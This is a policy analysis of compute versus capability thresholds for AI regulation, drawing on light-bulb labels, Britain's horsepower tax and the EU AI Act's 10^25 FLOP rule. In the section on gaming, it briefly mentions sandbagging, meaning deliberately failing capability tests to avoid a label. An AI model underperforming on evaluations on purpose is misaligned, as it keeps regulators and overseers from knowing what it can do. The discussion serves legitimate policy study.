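# Labelling AI systems by capability rather than by training compute

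## Labels, thresholds and what they can measure

Governments have begun to regulate some artificial intelligence (AI) models more strictly than others. These are the large general-purpose models that run products such as ChatGPT, and the fear is that the strongest of them could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A law or label can single out such models by the amount of computation used to train them or by tests of what they can do. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on computation, and presumes "systemic risk" once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train a model. US Executive Order 14409 of 2026 relies on testing, with a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

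When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state AI bill in 2024, he asked whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer newsletter article published the following month, defended the count of computations as the best tool for keeping the burden of regulation small. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents a similar disagreement among researchers. Some favour computation thresholds if regulators run them well, Sara Hooker would avoid them because she considers them poor stand-ins for risk, and others accept them only alongside closer measures of risk.

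### What a label does and what a threshold does

A label is a public statement of a product's class or performance, such as the letter grade on a refrigerator, and the buyer decides what to do about it. A threshold triggers duties. California's working group on AI policy, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), defined it as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. For example, US employers with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below a threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act and are exempt from its record-keeping rules.

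Some legal classes both determine how something is regulated and inform the public about it. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important", which brings closer supervision by the Federal Reserve and gives investors information about the bank. The EU's "systemic risk" class for AI models has the same two effects. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft, and customers and journalists will take the name as a judgement without looking up the duties.

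Small measurement errors matter more for a threshold than for a graded label. Most risks rise smoothly, but a threshold has a single cutoff, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it, and only one developer then has to meet the requirements. On a graded label, a refrigerator that just misses an A still gets a B.

The working group listed four things a threshold can measure, each with a precedent outside AI: the developer (workplace-injury rules partly exempt firms with at most ten employees), the cost of development, the model itself (US law caps the lead in children's products at 100 parts per million), and the impact (the EU watches online platforms more closely once they reach 45 million monthly users). It advised legislators to start from the purpose of the rule. Headcount or revenue may be enough if they want to spare small firms, but they should look at tests of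 a dangerous ability if they want to stop its misuse.

### Counting what goes in

An AI model consists largely of parameters, a very long list of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step as it works through training data. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. People often confuse FLOP, which measures an amount of work, with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote.

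*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26, though real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. On the paper's rather optimistic assumptions about rental prices, the computing would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

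Training compute is simple to add up, but it is harder to decide what to include. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of text and then refine it with further training. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training, since refinement usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote. The EU counts both. Neither figure includes inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request.

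### Testing what comes out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it properly and gives it tools and enough inference compute. Evaluators call this work elicitation. A benchmark score is evidence of capability, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the test conditions.

The clearest measurements of how test budgets affect scores come from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to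 10 million tokens lifted the average success rate by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger budget added 0.3 points.

These figures call for some caution because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as its average. The team also let models submit many answers and credited a run if any of them was right, and in half the runs it told the model whether each answer was correct. This is more generous than an ordinary exam, but it is realistic for some dangerous tasks, because a hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

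The pattern across generations matters more for regulators than the averages. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the inference budget grew. A test with a small fixed budget will therefore tend to understate the newest models most, and those are the models thresholds are meant to identify. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a curve over inference compute. This is scientifically sound but awkward to write into law, because a threshold needs one number and somebody has to choose the point on the curve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes heavy use of inference compute as widespread among developers.

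### Models and systems

People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which adds tools, safeguards and settings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the boundary between model and system blurred nearly everywhere. It proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the weights (the main parameters) belong to the model, while the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, or a database the chatbot uses, belong to the system.

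In China's AlienChat case, the court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

Training compute is a property of the model alone, but a capability test always runs on a system, because the evaluator has to supply at least an interface and often tools. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, gave their models a command line and a programming environment for three of the five benchmarks. If a company adds a filter that refuses hacking requests, its product becomes safer but the model remains just as capable. This matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. A law that labels "AI systems" by capability therefore has to specify whether it means the model alone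 or the full system.

### From compute to risk

Newsom contrasted computation with "actual risks", and capability comes between them. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and formulas known as scaling laws describe this relationship. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these relationships is exact. Some abilities improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models did worse, at least for a while. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

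Each imperfect relationship between compute and risk weakens the correlation between them. If, for illustration, each of the three relationships were linear with a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute would correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Capability, which is one link away from risk, would correlate with it at 0.8. This is why critics call compute a proxy, a quantity that regulators measure because it is easier to measure than the one that matters. Capability is also a proxy, but it is more closely related to risk.

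*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute to decide which developers come under scrutiny and must take basic precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. Capability tests then trigger heavier measures, including a pause if necessary. Ideally, these decisions would be based directly on risk, as they are in other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that confidently, so the paper recommends using risk indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much added likelihood of, say, a biological attack it will accept, then works out what capability would push the likelihood past that point, and sets the threshold there.

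The logic is that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, while a precise one can trigger more demanding duties. But because the compute threshold comes first, if a capable model falls below it, nobody is obliged to run the capability test that would have revealed what the model can do. Heim and Koessler knew that compute might become a worse guide but expected any change to be gradual, which now looks too optimistic. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) was citing pre-training compute as "a good example of how a proxy can go wrong", because later rounds of training and inference compute had come to matter much more. *Beyond Training* (2026) keeps compute as a first screen during training but denies that it governs anything after that.

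### Six questions for any measure

The same six questions apply to the grade on a refrigerator and to a threshold in an AI law: whether the measure tracks what matters, whether anyone can know it before release, whether an outsider can check it, what it costs to obtain, whether the maker can game it, and how fast it becomes outdated. The California report raises much the same concerns, and lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) ask for definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, and stay clear and flexible. In 2024, Heim and Koessler scored eleven possible measures in a first-pass table, and four of those measures matter most here.

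| Question | Training compute | Capability tests | Number of users | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | High |
| Known before release? | Yes, even before training | Yes, but not before training | Sometimes | Yes |
| Ease of outside checking | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Low |
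| Difficulty of gaming | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| How often it needs updating | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

The strongest argument for using compute is timing. Developers budget for a training run in advance, so they know early whether a law will apply and can protect the model while they are still building it. They can't get a test score until they have a model to test. The California report points out that a law can hardly require careful handling of training data from a developer who learns only after release that the law applies.

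Outside checking is less settled than the table suggests. Heim and Koessler rate compute highly because cloud companies can see how much of it a customer uses without seeing any secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* leans towards capability tests, because outsiders may be able to repeat them but cannot confirm a compute figure unless someone monitors the machines. Both are right, since data-centre records are easier to inspect before release, while anyone with access can run a benchmark afterwards. Where no outsider can check at all, the regulated company decides for itself whether the law covers it. The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that met with widespread "null compliance". Employers could decide that the rule didn't apply to them, so when one showed no audit, nobody could tell whether it had broken the law.

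Training compute no longer looks as hard to game as it once did. A developer can game a capability label by failing a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, or by choosing a flattering set of tests. But *Beyond Training* also cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold: refining a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute.

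Compute thresholds and benchmarks both become outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. But they also bring that capability within reach of start-ups and universities, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them, which is a reason to raise it. Benchmarks become saturated when the best models all score near the top, and then no longer distinguish between those models.

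### Two kinds of error

An invented example illustrates these weaknesses. A country has twenty AI models on the market, four of which could break into a hospital's network, and its parliament requires safety testing for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Five models exceed the threshold, and three of them are dangerous. The other two are false positives, and their developers pay for tests that find nothing. The fourth dangerous model, Wren, is a false negative. It was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer used efficient training methods and gives it a lot of computing time to work through each problem.

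Parliament responds by lowering the line to 3 × 10^25. That catches Wren but also six more harmless models, raising the number of false positives from two to eight. Real legislators face the same trade-off. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, and found that limits tight enough to block the campaigns would disrupt a good deal of business and academic use.

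So parliament switches to a capability threshold and requires safeguards for any model that solves at least half the tasks in a hacking test. Wren solves 42% when evaluators allow 1 million tokens per task, but it would have solved 55% with 10 million. Wren is a false negative again, this time because of the token limit.

Choosing how many of each error to accept is a political decision, and Brundage and colleagues note that different groups will tolerate different mixes. One remedy they discuss is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would spare harmless models above the threshold. Exemptions would not address Wren, whose developer has no reason to contact the regulator.

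## Light bulbs and taxed horsepower: labels based on a proxy

Compact fluorescent light bulbs resemble Wren, the invented model that matched its rivals with far less training compute. For most of the twentieth century, shops sold bulbs by the watt, which measures the electrical power a bulb draws, and customers took the number as a measure of brightness. Wattage was no longer a reliable guide to brightness once compact fluorescents arrived, because they gave the same light for a quarter of the power. Similarly, British motorists between the wars paid tax on a "horsepower" that officials calculated from the size of the engine's cylinders, and by the late 1930s some cars produced more than five times that figure.

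### From watts to lumens

An incandescent bulb shines because electricity heats a tungsten wire until it glows. Nearly all household bulbs once worked this way, and they all turned most of their electricity into heat, so more watts reliably meant more light. Light output is measured in lumens. The table uses figures from the *Appliance Labeling Rule* (2010) of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates bulb packaging. The wattage of the light-emitting diode (LED) bulb is from a guide by the manufacturer Feit Electric, *How to Read & Understand a Light Bulb Lighting Facts Label*.

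| Bulb | Power drawn | Light output | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 60 watts | about 800 lumens | 13 |
| Incandescent | 100 watts | 1,600 lumens | 16 |
| Compact fluorescent | 25 watts | 1,600 lumens | 64 |
| LED sold as "60-watt equivalent" | about 10 watts | about 800 lumens | 80 |

Among incandescent bulbs, more watts meant more light, though not in exact proportion, because larger bulbs give slightly more lumens per watt. A shopper who knew that 40 watts suited a hallway and 100 watts a reading lamp didn't need to know the lumens. Across technologies, though, watts can put bulbs in the wrong order. A shopper who picks a 60-watt incandescent over a 25-watt fluorescent because it has more watts gets half the light and uses more than twice the power.

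In 2007 Congress passed efficiency standards that would phase out conventional incandescent bulbs starting in 2012, and it told the FTC to reconsider the label. The old label, which dated from 1994, already gave lumens, the better measure, along with watts and hours of life, but buyers had continued to shop by watts. The FTC's *Appliance Labeling Rule* (2009), which proposed changing the label, cites a Canadian survey in which 64% of respondents explained watts as brightness and only 42% came close to the correct meaning.

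In a 2009 experiment, the FTC also showed labels of various designs to about 5,600 people who had recently bought bulbs or expected to, and asked them to choose the brightest bulb. When watts were the only description on the front of the package, 59% chose correctly, compared with 67% when the front had no watts. The improvement was modest and the sample was not nationally representative, but the experiment is good evidence for taking watts off the front. It took place before the new packages went on sale, so it doesn't show whether shoppers came to understand lumens afterwards.

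The final rule, published in July 2010, put lumens on the front under the word "Brightness", next to an estimated yearly energy cost. Watts moved to the fifth line of a "Lighting Facts" panel on the side or back, because people still need to check that a bulb doesn't exceed the maximum for their lamp. Manufacturers also had to print lumens on the bulb itself, so that someone replacing it years later could match it without the box. The FTC's *Appliance Labeling Rule* (2011) moved the effective date from July 2011 to 1 January 2012 to give manufacturers more time, and it exempted incandescent bulbs that efficiency standards would phase out within a year of the new date. The phase-out of the 100-watt incandescent began the same day, according to Electrical Contractor (2012), a trade magazine.

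To reduce the confusion, manufacturers were already printing claims such as "13W=60W" on fluorescent bulbs. Several groups wanted the official label to include this "watt-equivalent" figure. The FTC refused because that would have kept people thinking in watts, but it let manufacturers print the figure elsewhere on the package while buyers adjusted.

The meaning of a watt-equivalent depends on the old bulb it refers to. Many 60-watt incandescents were rated at 800 lumens, yet Feit Electric equates 60 watts with 900. One manufacturer's 2008 catalogue listed a standard 75-watt bulb at over 1,100 lumens and a 75-watt reflector bulb, which aims its light in one direction, at under 700. Effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms, depends on a reference point in the same way.

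### What an output unit requires

The lumen was defined long before it was needed on packages. It measures light as people see it, rather than the light's physical energy. The eye is most sensitive to green, so one watt of green light at a wavelength of 555 nanometres counts as 683 lumens. One watt of deep red at 700 nanometres counts as about 3, and one watt of invisible infrared, where an incandescent bulb emits most of its energy, counts as zero. The International Commission on Illumination agreed on a standard curve of the eye's sensitivity in 1924. To get lumens, a laboratory in effect multiplies the light at each wavelength by that curve and adds up the results.

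A technician can put the bulb inside a hollow sphere with a white lining, which spreads the light evenly, and compare a detector's reading with the reading for a lamp of known output. Any competent laboratory can repeat this routine measurement, and it needs no elicitation of the kind AI models need. Compact fluorescent bulbs can take a few minutes to reach full brightness, so the technician lets them warm up first. After that, a bulb at the right voltage gives a steady output, whereas an AI model's score can depend heavily on its token budget.

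Even with such a convenient unit, official testing lagged behind the products. When the FTC wrote its 1994 rule, the Department of Energy had no approved test for household bulbs, so the FTC suspended a requirement that manufacturers report their results. It lifted the suspension in 2010 for every type except LEDs. These were the newest type, and the one for which watts were the worst guide to brightness, but they still had no approved test. The department urged the FTC to require an industry procedure called LM-79. The FTC accepted LM-79 as adequate proof of a claim but would not make it compulsory, because it had not asked for public comment on doing so.

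The change in bulb technology broke the link between watts and brightness, and it also meant that buyers had to compare qualities they had taken for granted, so one number was no longer enough. Colour had mattered little when almost every bulb gave the same yellowish light, but the newer bulbs ranged from yellowish through white to a cold blue. The Lighting Facts panel shows colour on a scale from "warm" to "cool". It also gives the bulb's lifetime in years, assuming three hours of use a day, and warns about mercury in fluorescent bulbs.

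The FTC left several measures off the bulb label. It rejected a rating for how faithfully a bulb shows colours because the law was about to set a minimum of 80 out of 100, and buyers could not see differences above that. It rejected lumens per watt, the engineers' measure of efficiency, because people who saw it did worse on most questions about energy use and because it could lead them to buy a brighter bulb than they needed. It rejected a five-star scale because the ratings would have become outdated as standards rose, as European appliance grades did. The industry asked to round lumens to the nearest hundred, to match the familiar classes of 40, 60, 75 and 100 watts. The FTC allowed rounding only to the nearest five, because a dim bulb of 351 lumens would otherwise have been labelled 400.

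### Britain's horsepower tax

Britain began to tax cars by horsepower in 1910, and in 1921 it simplified the charge to £1 a year per horsepower, as Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* recounts. No official measured the engine's power. The Treasury used a formula that bears the name of the Royal Automobile Club (RAC), and Commercial Motor's *Rating Measurements for Carriage Taxes* (1913) printed the regulations in full. For an ordinary petrol engine the calculation was:

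taxed horsepower = (bore in inches)² × number of cylinders ÷ 2.5

The bore is the diameter of the cylinder, the tube in which burning fuel pushes a piston. The formula leaves out the stroke, the distance the piston travels, because it assumes a fixed piston speed. At a given speed, a longer stroke delivers more energy per push but fewer pushes per minute, so the power stays the same. An engine's power depends on the pressure on the piston, the piston's area and its speed. Engineers of the time could take a typical pressure of 90 pounds per square inch and a typical speed of 1,000 feet per minute. Multiplying the two by the piston's area, 0.785 × bore², gives about 70,700 × bore² foot-pounds per minute. In a four-stroke engine, only one stroke in four delivers power, and one horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, so each cylinder yields 0.54 × bore² horsepower. If friction takes a quarter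 of that, 0.4 × bore² remains, which is the same as dividing bore² by 2.5.

The formula worked well at first. Ford's Model T had four cylinders with a bore of 3.75 inches, which gives 22.5 horsepower, and the motoring writer Simanaitis (2013) puts its real output at 20 to 22. The Austin Seven, Britain's most popular small car of the 1920s, shows the start of the drift. From 1923 its four cylinders had a bore of 56 millimetres, or 2.205 inches:

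2.205² × 4 ÷ 2.5 = 7.8 taxed horsepower

The engine produced about 10.5 horsepower, a third more than its rating. Owners paid £8 in tax, because the schedule in the Irish Statute Book's *Finance Act, 1920* (1920) (Ireland was still part of the United Kingdom) charged £6 for cars rated up to 7 horsepower and, for cars rated higher, £1 for each unit or part of a unit of horsepower. The first version of the car had a bore of 54 millimetres and a rating of 7.2, which also cost £8. Austin could enlarge the engine in 1923 without raising its customers' tax, because a four-cylinder car reached the next tax class only at a bore of 56.8 millimetres.

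The Austin's stroke was 76 millimetres. With a stroke equal to its bore, the engine would have had a capacity of about 550 cubic centimetres instead of 747, and the tax would have been the same. Other designers followed, with much longer strokes relative to the bore. *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, an engineering paper from after the tax had ended, reports that many of them thought the formula a burden and felt almost forced into narrow bores and long strokes. A piston with a long stroke has to move faster at any given engine speed, which strains the bearings, and many small British cars broke down when owners abroad drove them at 60 miles an hour for long periods. Narrow cylinders also left little room for overhead valves, a more efficient layout, which delayed their adoption.

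Officials anticipated this problem early. Regulation 6 of the Treasury's 1912 rules let them substitute an engine's real average power if its "exceptional design or construction" made the formula's result substantially too low, and Commercial Motor took the clause to be aimed at very long strokes. A clause limited to "exceptional" engines can catch one odd design, but it is much less effective once the whole industry builds engines the same way.

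The tax may also have changed which cars people bought. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1947), Lord Lucas of Chilworth said that designers had become "tax dodgers" who competed to advertise low ratings. By his figures, cars of 10 horsepower or less rose from 25% of the home market in 1927 to over 70% in 1939, while exports stagnated. Lucas had spent years in the motor industry and was campaigning for a different tax. His figures alone don't show how much the tax contributed, since small cars were also cheaper to buy and run.

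The tax also had defenders. Sir Gifford Fox, an MP who spoke for the Nuffield group of car makers in a 1945 debate recorded in Hansard, credited it with helping British manufacturers to thrive. It hit large American cars hardest. The yearly charge on a Model T had risen from 6 guineas (£6.30) to £23, according to Motor Sport's *Matters of moment, May 1991* (1991), and Lucas himself said that fear of American competition had played a large part in the tax's introduction. The tax could still be useful to a government that wanted protection as well as revenue, even though it was based on a poor measure of power.

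### Better engines and thinner cylinders

Watts stopped being a good proxy for brightness because bulb technology changed. Makers of fluorescent bulbs wanted buyers to know how bright they were, so they voluntarily printed the watt-equivalent on the package. Under the horsepower tax, by contrast, carmakers gained from a low rating. Some openly advertised the gap between taxed and real horsepower. The Alvis 12/70 of 1938, for example, was named for its taxed horsepower followed by its real horsepower.

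Technological change also widened the gap between taxed and actual horsepower, and a rough calculation separates its effect from that of the long stroke. The Standard Flying Twelve, an ordinary family car of 1935, produced 44 horsepower against a rating of 12, or 3.7 times as much. A rating of 12 from four cylinders implies a bore of about 70 millimetres, and the engine's 1.6 litres then imply a stroke of about 105. With a stroke equal to the bore, the capacity would have been a little over 1 litre, so the long stroke made the engine about 1.5 times as large for the same tax. If power rises in proportion to capacity, better engines account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the stroke, because a short-stroke engine can turn faster and recover some of the difference. Most of the gap therefore came from progress that would have happened under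 any tax.

The two causes have different effects after the rule is dropped. When Britain dropped the formula, engines kept their extra power, but *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines* found designers moving towards cylinders about as wide as their stroke. The effect on design also depends on the size of the penalty. Some American states used the same formula to set licence fees, but the fees were too small to affect design much. Italy taxed engines above 2 litres heavily after the 1973 oil crisis, and its car makers fitted turbochargers, which add power without adding capacity.

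A regulator can correct for technological change with a conversion. The Finance Act did this crudely by refunding a quarter of the tax on engines built before 1913, which gave less power for the same rating. A conversion does not stop avoidance, because makers design to the new formula instead. Technological change and avoidance are also problems for thresholds based on training compute. Legislators can revise a threshold as algorithms improve, but developers can then plan training runs to finish just under the new one, as car makers designed engines to suit the tax formula.

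Britain first replaced the horsepower tax with another proxy, engine capacity. From January 1947, new cars were taxed at £1 per 100 cubic centimetres, which no longer favoured long-stroke engines but still favoured small ones. Fox had defended the narrow steps, since with wide ones a maker whose engine fell near the bottom of a band would pay as much as a rival with a much larger engine. Lucas thought narrow steps encouraged makers to build an engine for every tax class, when they needed to build a few models in large numbers. He wanted to stop basing the tax on vehicle measurements, and pointed to lorries, which were taxed by unladen weight, so that designers considered the weight class before the load. He proposed a flat registration fee plus a tax on fuel, so that the people who drove most would pay most. The capacity tax lasted a year. In 1948 it was replaced by a flat rate of £10 for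 every car registered since the start of 1947.

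## The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" by capability. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs to this class. The company that provides the model can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add models trained with less compute. Corrections play a much larger role here than they did under the horsepower formula, where Britain's Treasury let officials use an engine's real power only when the formula misjudged an engine of exceptional design.

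### How a model enters the class

The class covers only general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Those models can't be identified from a list of tasks, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute for this question too. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. Some models meet these criteria but don't qualify, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech, while others qualify without meeting them. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

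Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In principle, evaluators establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, made on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

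The definition is relative, and the European Commission accepts that the required capability will rise as the best models improve. The 10^25 FLOP threshold does not rise automatically. A model that barely crosses it in 2026 is therefore initially presumed by law to match the world's best, even if it is years behind them.

*Article 52*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, because they reserve the chips in advance. According to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, companies plan their computing infrastructure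 three to twelve months ahead, when the estimate is still very rough. They can be confident of the total once they commit chips to a final design, between a few days and two weeks before training. The notification therefore reaches the Commission before the model exists and gives it little information about what the model will be able to do.

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong can contest it in its notification. The provider bears the burden of proving that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The European Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A capable model with a good filter still belongs to the class, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. Filing an objection doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission agrees with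 the objection, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties have applied since the model met the condition.

For a model below the line, the Commission can turn to the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in for it such as cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output
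- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it
- the number of registered end-users

Only the fifth criterion measures capability directly. The first three measure what went into the model, and the last two measure how widely people use it. After a model is designated, its provider can ask for a reassessment every six months if it has new reasons.

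A model that matches the best in the world legally belongs to the class whatever its compute, but nobody has to report it unless it passes a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines set two such thresholds. One is 10^25 FLOP, and the other applies to companies that heavily modify a model already in the class. The Commission could add benchmarks through a delegated act, a secondary law that it adopts itself, and a companion study in the same JRC collection proposes a way to do so. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 put the criteria for systemic risk among the year's lower priorities. In practice, Wren, the invented model trained with little compute, would remain outside the class until the Commission or its scientific panel noticed it.

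### What the class requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. The evaluation must use state-of-the-art methods and include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and the security must cover both the model and the machines it runs on. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not if the model is classed as having systemic risk. Following the EU's Code of Practice is one accepted way to comply.

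These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content.

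The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Counting the operations

A developer can count FLOP from the machines or from the model, and the Commission accepts either method. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, shows how they work. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

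training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For language models it usually lies between 20% and 60%, because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. If they ran for 70 days, or 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the total would be:

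16,384 × 6.05 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The 70 days and 40% utilisation are illustrative assumptions, though both are within the normal range that Erben and colleagues give. The result is sensitive to both, and at 30% utilisation the same run would come to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The parameter method ignores the machines. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That gives:

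training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama's training used about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula omits some of the computation that relates distant words to each other, which grows with the length of the text. About 5% of Llama's training used passages of 131,000 tokens instead of about 8,000. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula was about 6% too low. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the developer counts only those active parameters.

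Llama's training compute is about four times the threshold by any of these estimates, but for a model close to the threshold, the choice of method can decide whether it crosses. Across 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose the parameter method gives 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and the hardware method gives 1.26 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 1.06 × 10^25 and above the threshold. The Commission instead lets the provider choose any method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so the provider could report 0.9 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold.

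### What belongs in the total

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which under its introductory text (recital 111) includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out refinement after pre-training because it took little compute, because researchers derived the scaling laws from pre-training compute, and because companies refine the same model many times. Their advice was easier to defend when refinement was a very small share of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that refining Llama on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, refinement took about 20% of the total.

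For the remaining cases, Erben and colleagues suggest counting a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They test this rule on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 500 times the 10^11 or so needed to learn from it. Leaving out the self-play would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The rule includes self-play because the games came from the program's own developing strategy and would have been much less useful for training another program.

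Under the looser principle in the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The two approaches agree on much but differ on synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are public |
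| Training the larger model in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training auxiliary models | Leave out, unless the two models train each other | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging separately trained models | Count any shared base once, then add the extra training | Count the compute used to train the merged weights |

Erben and colleagues give several reasons for leaving synthetic data out of the compute total. A developer can store the data and use them for many models, as it can with human writing. The compute per useful example also varies widely, because one company may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. A company that bought its data from a supplier may not know how much compute was used to generate them. The Commission had less freedom, since recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data. Under its approach, if a developer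 generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count toward the total. Public data are exempt, so a developer close to the threshold could reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data.

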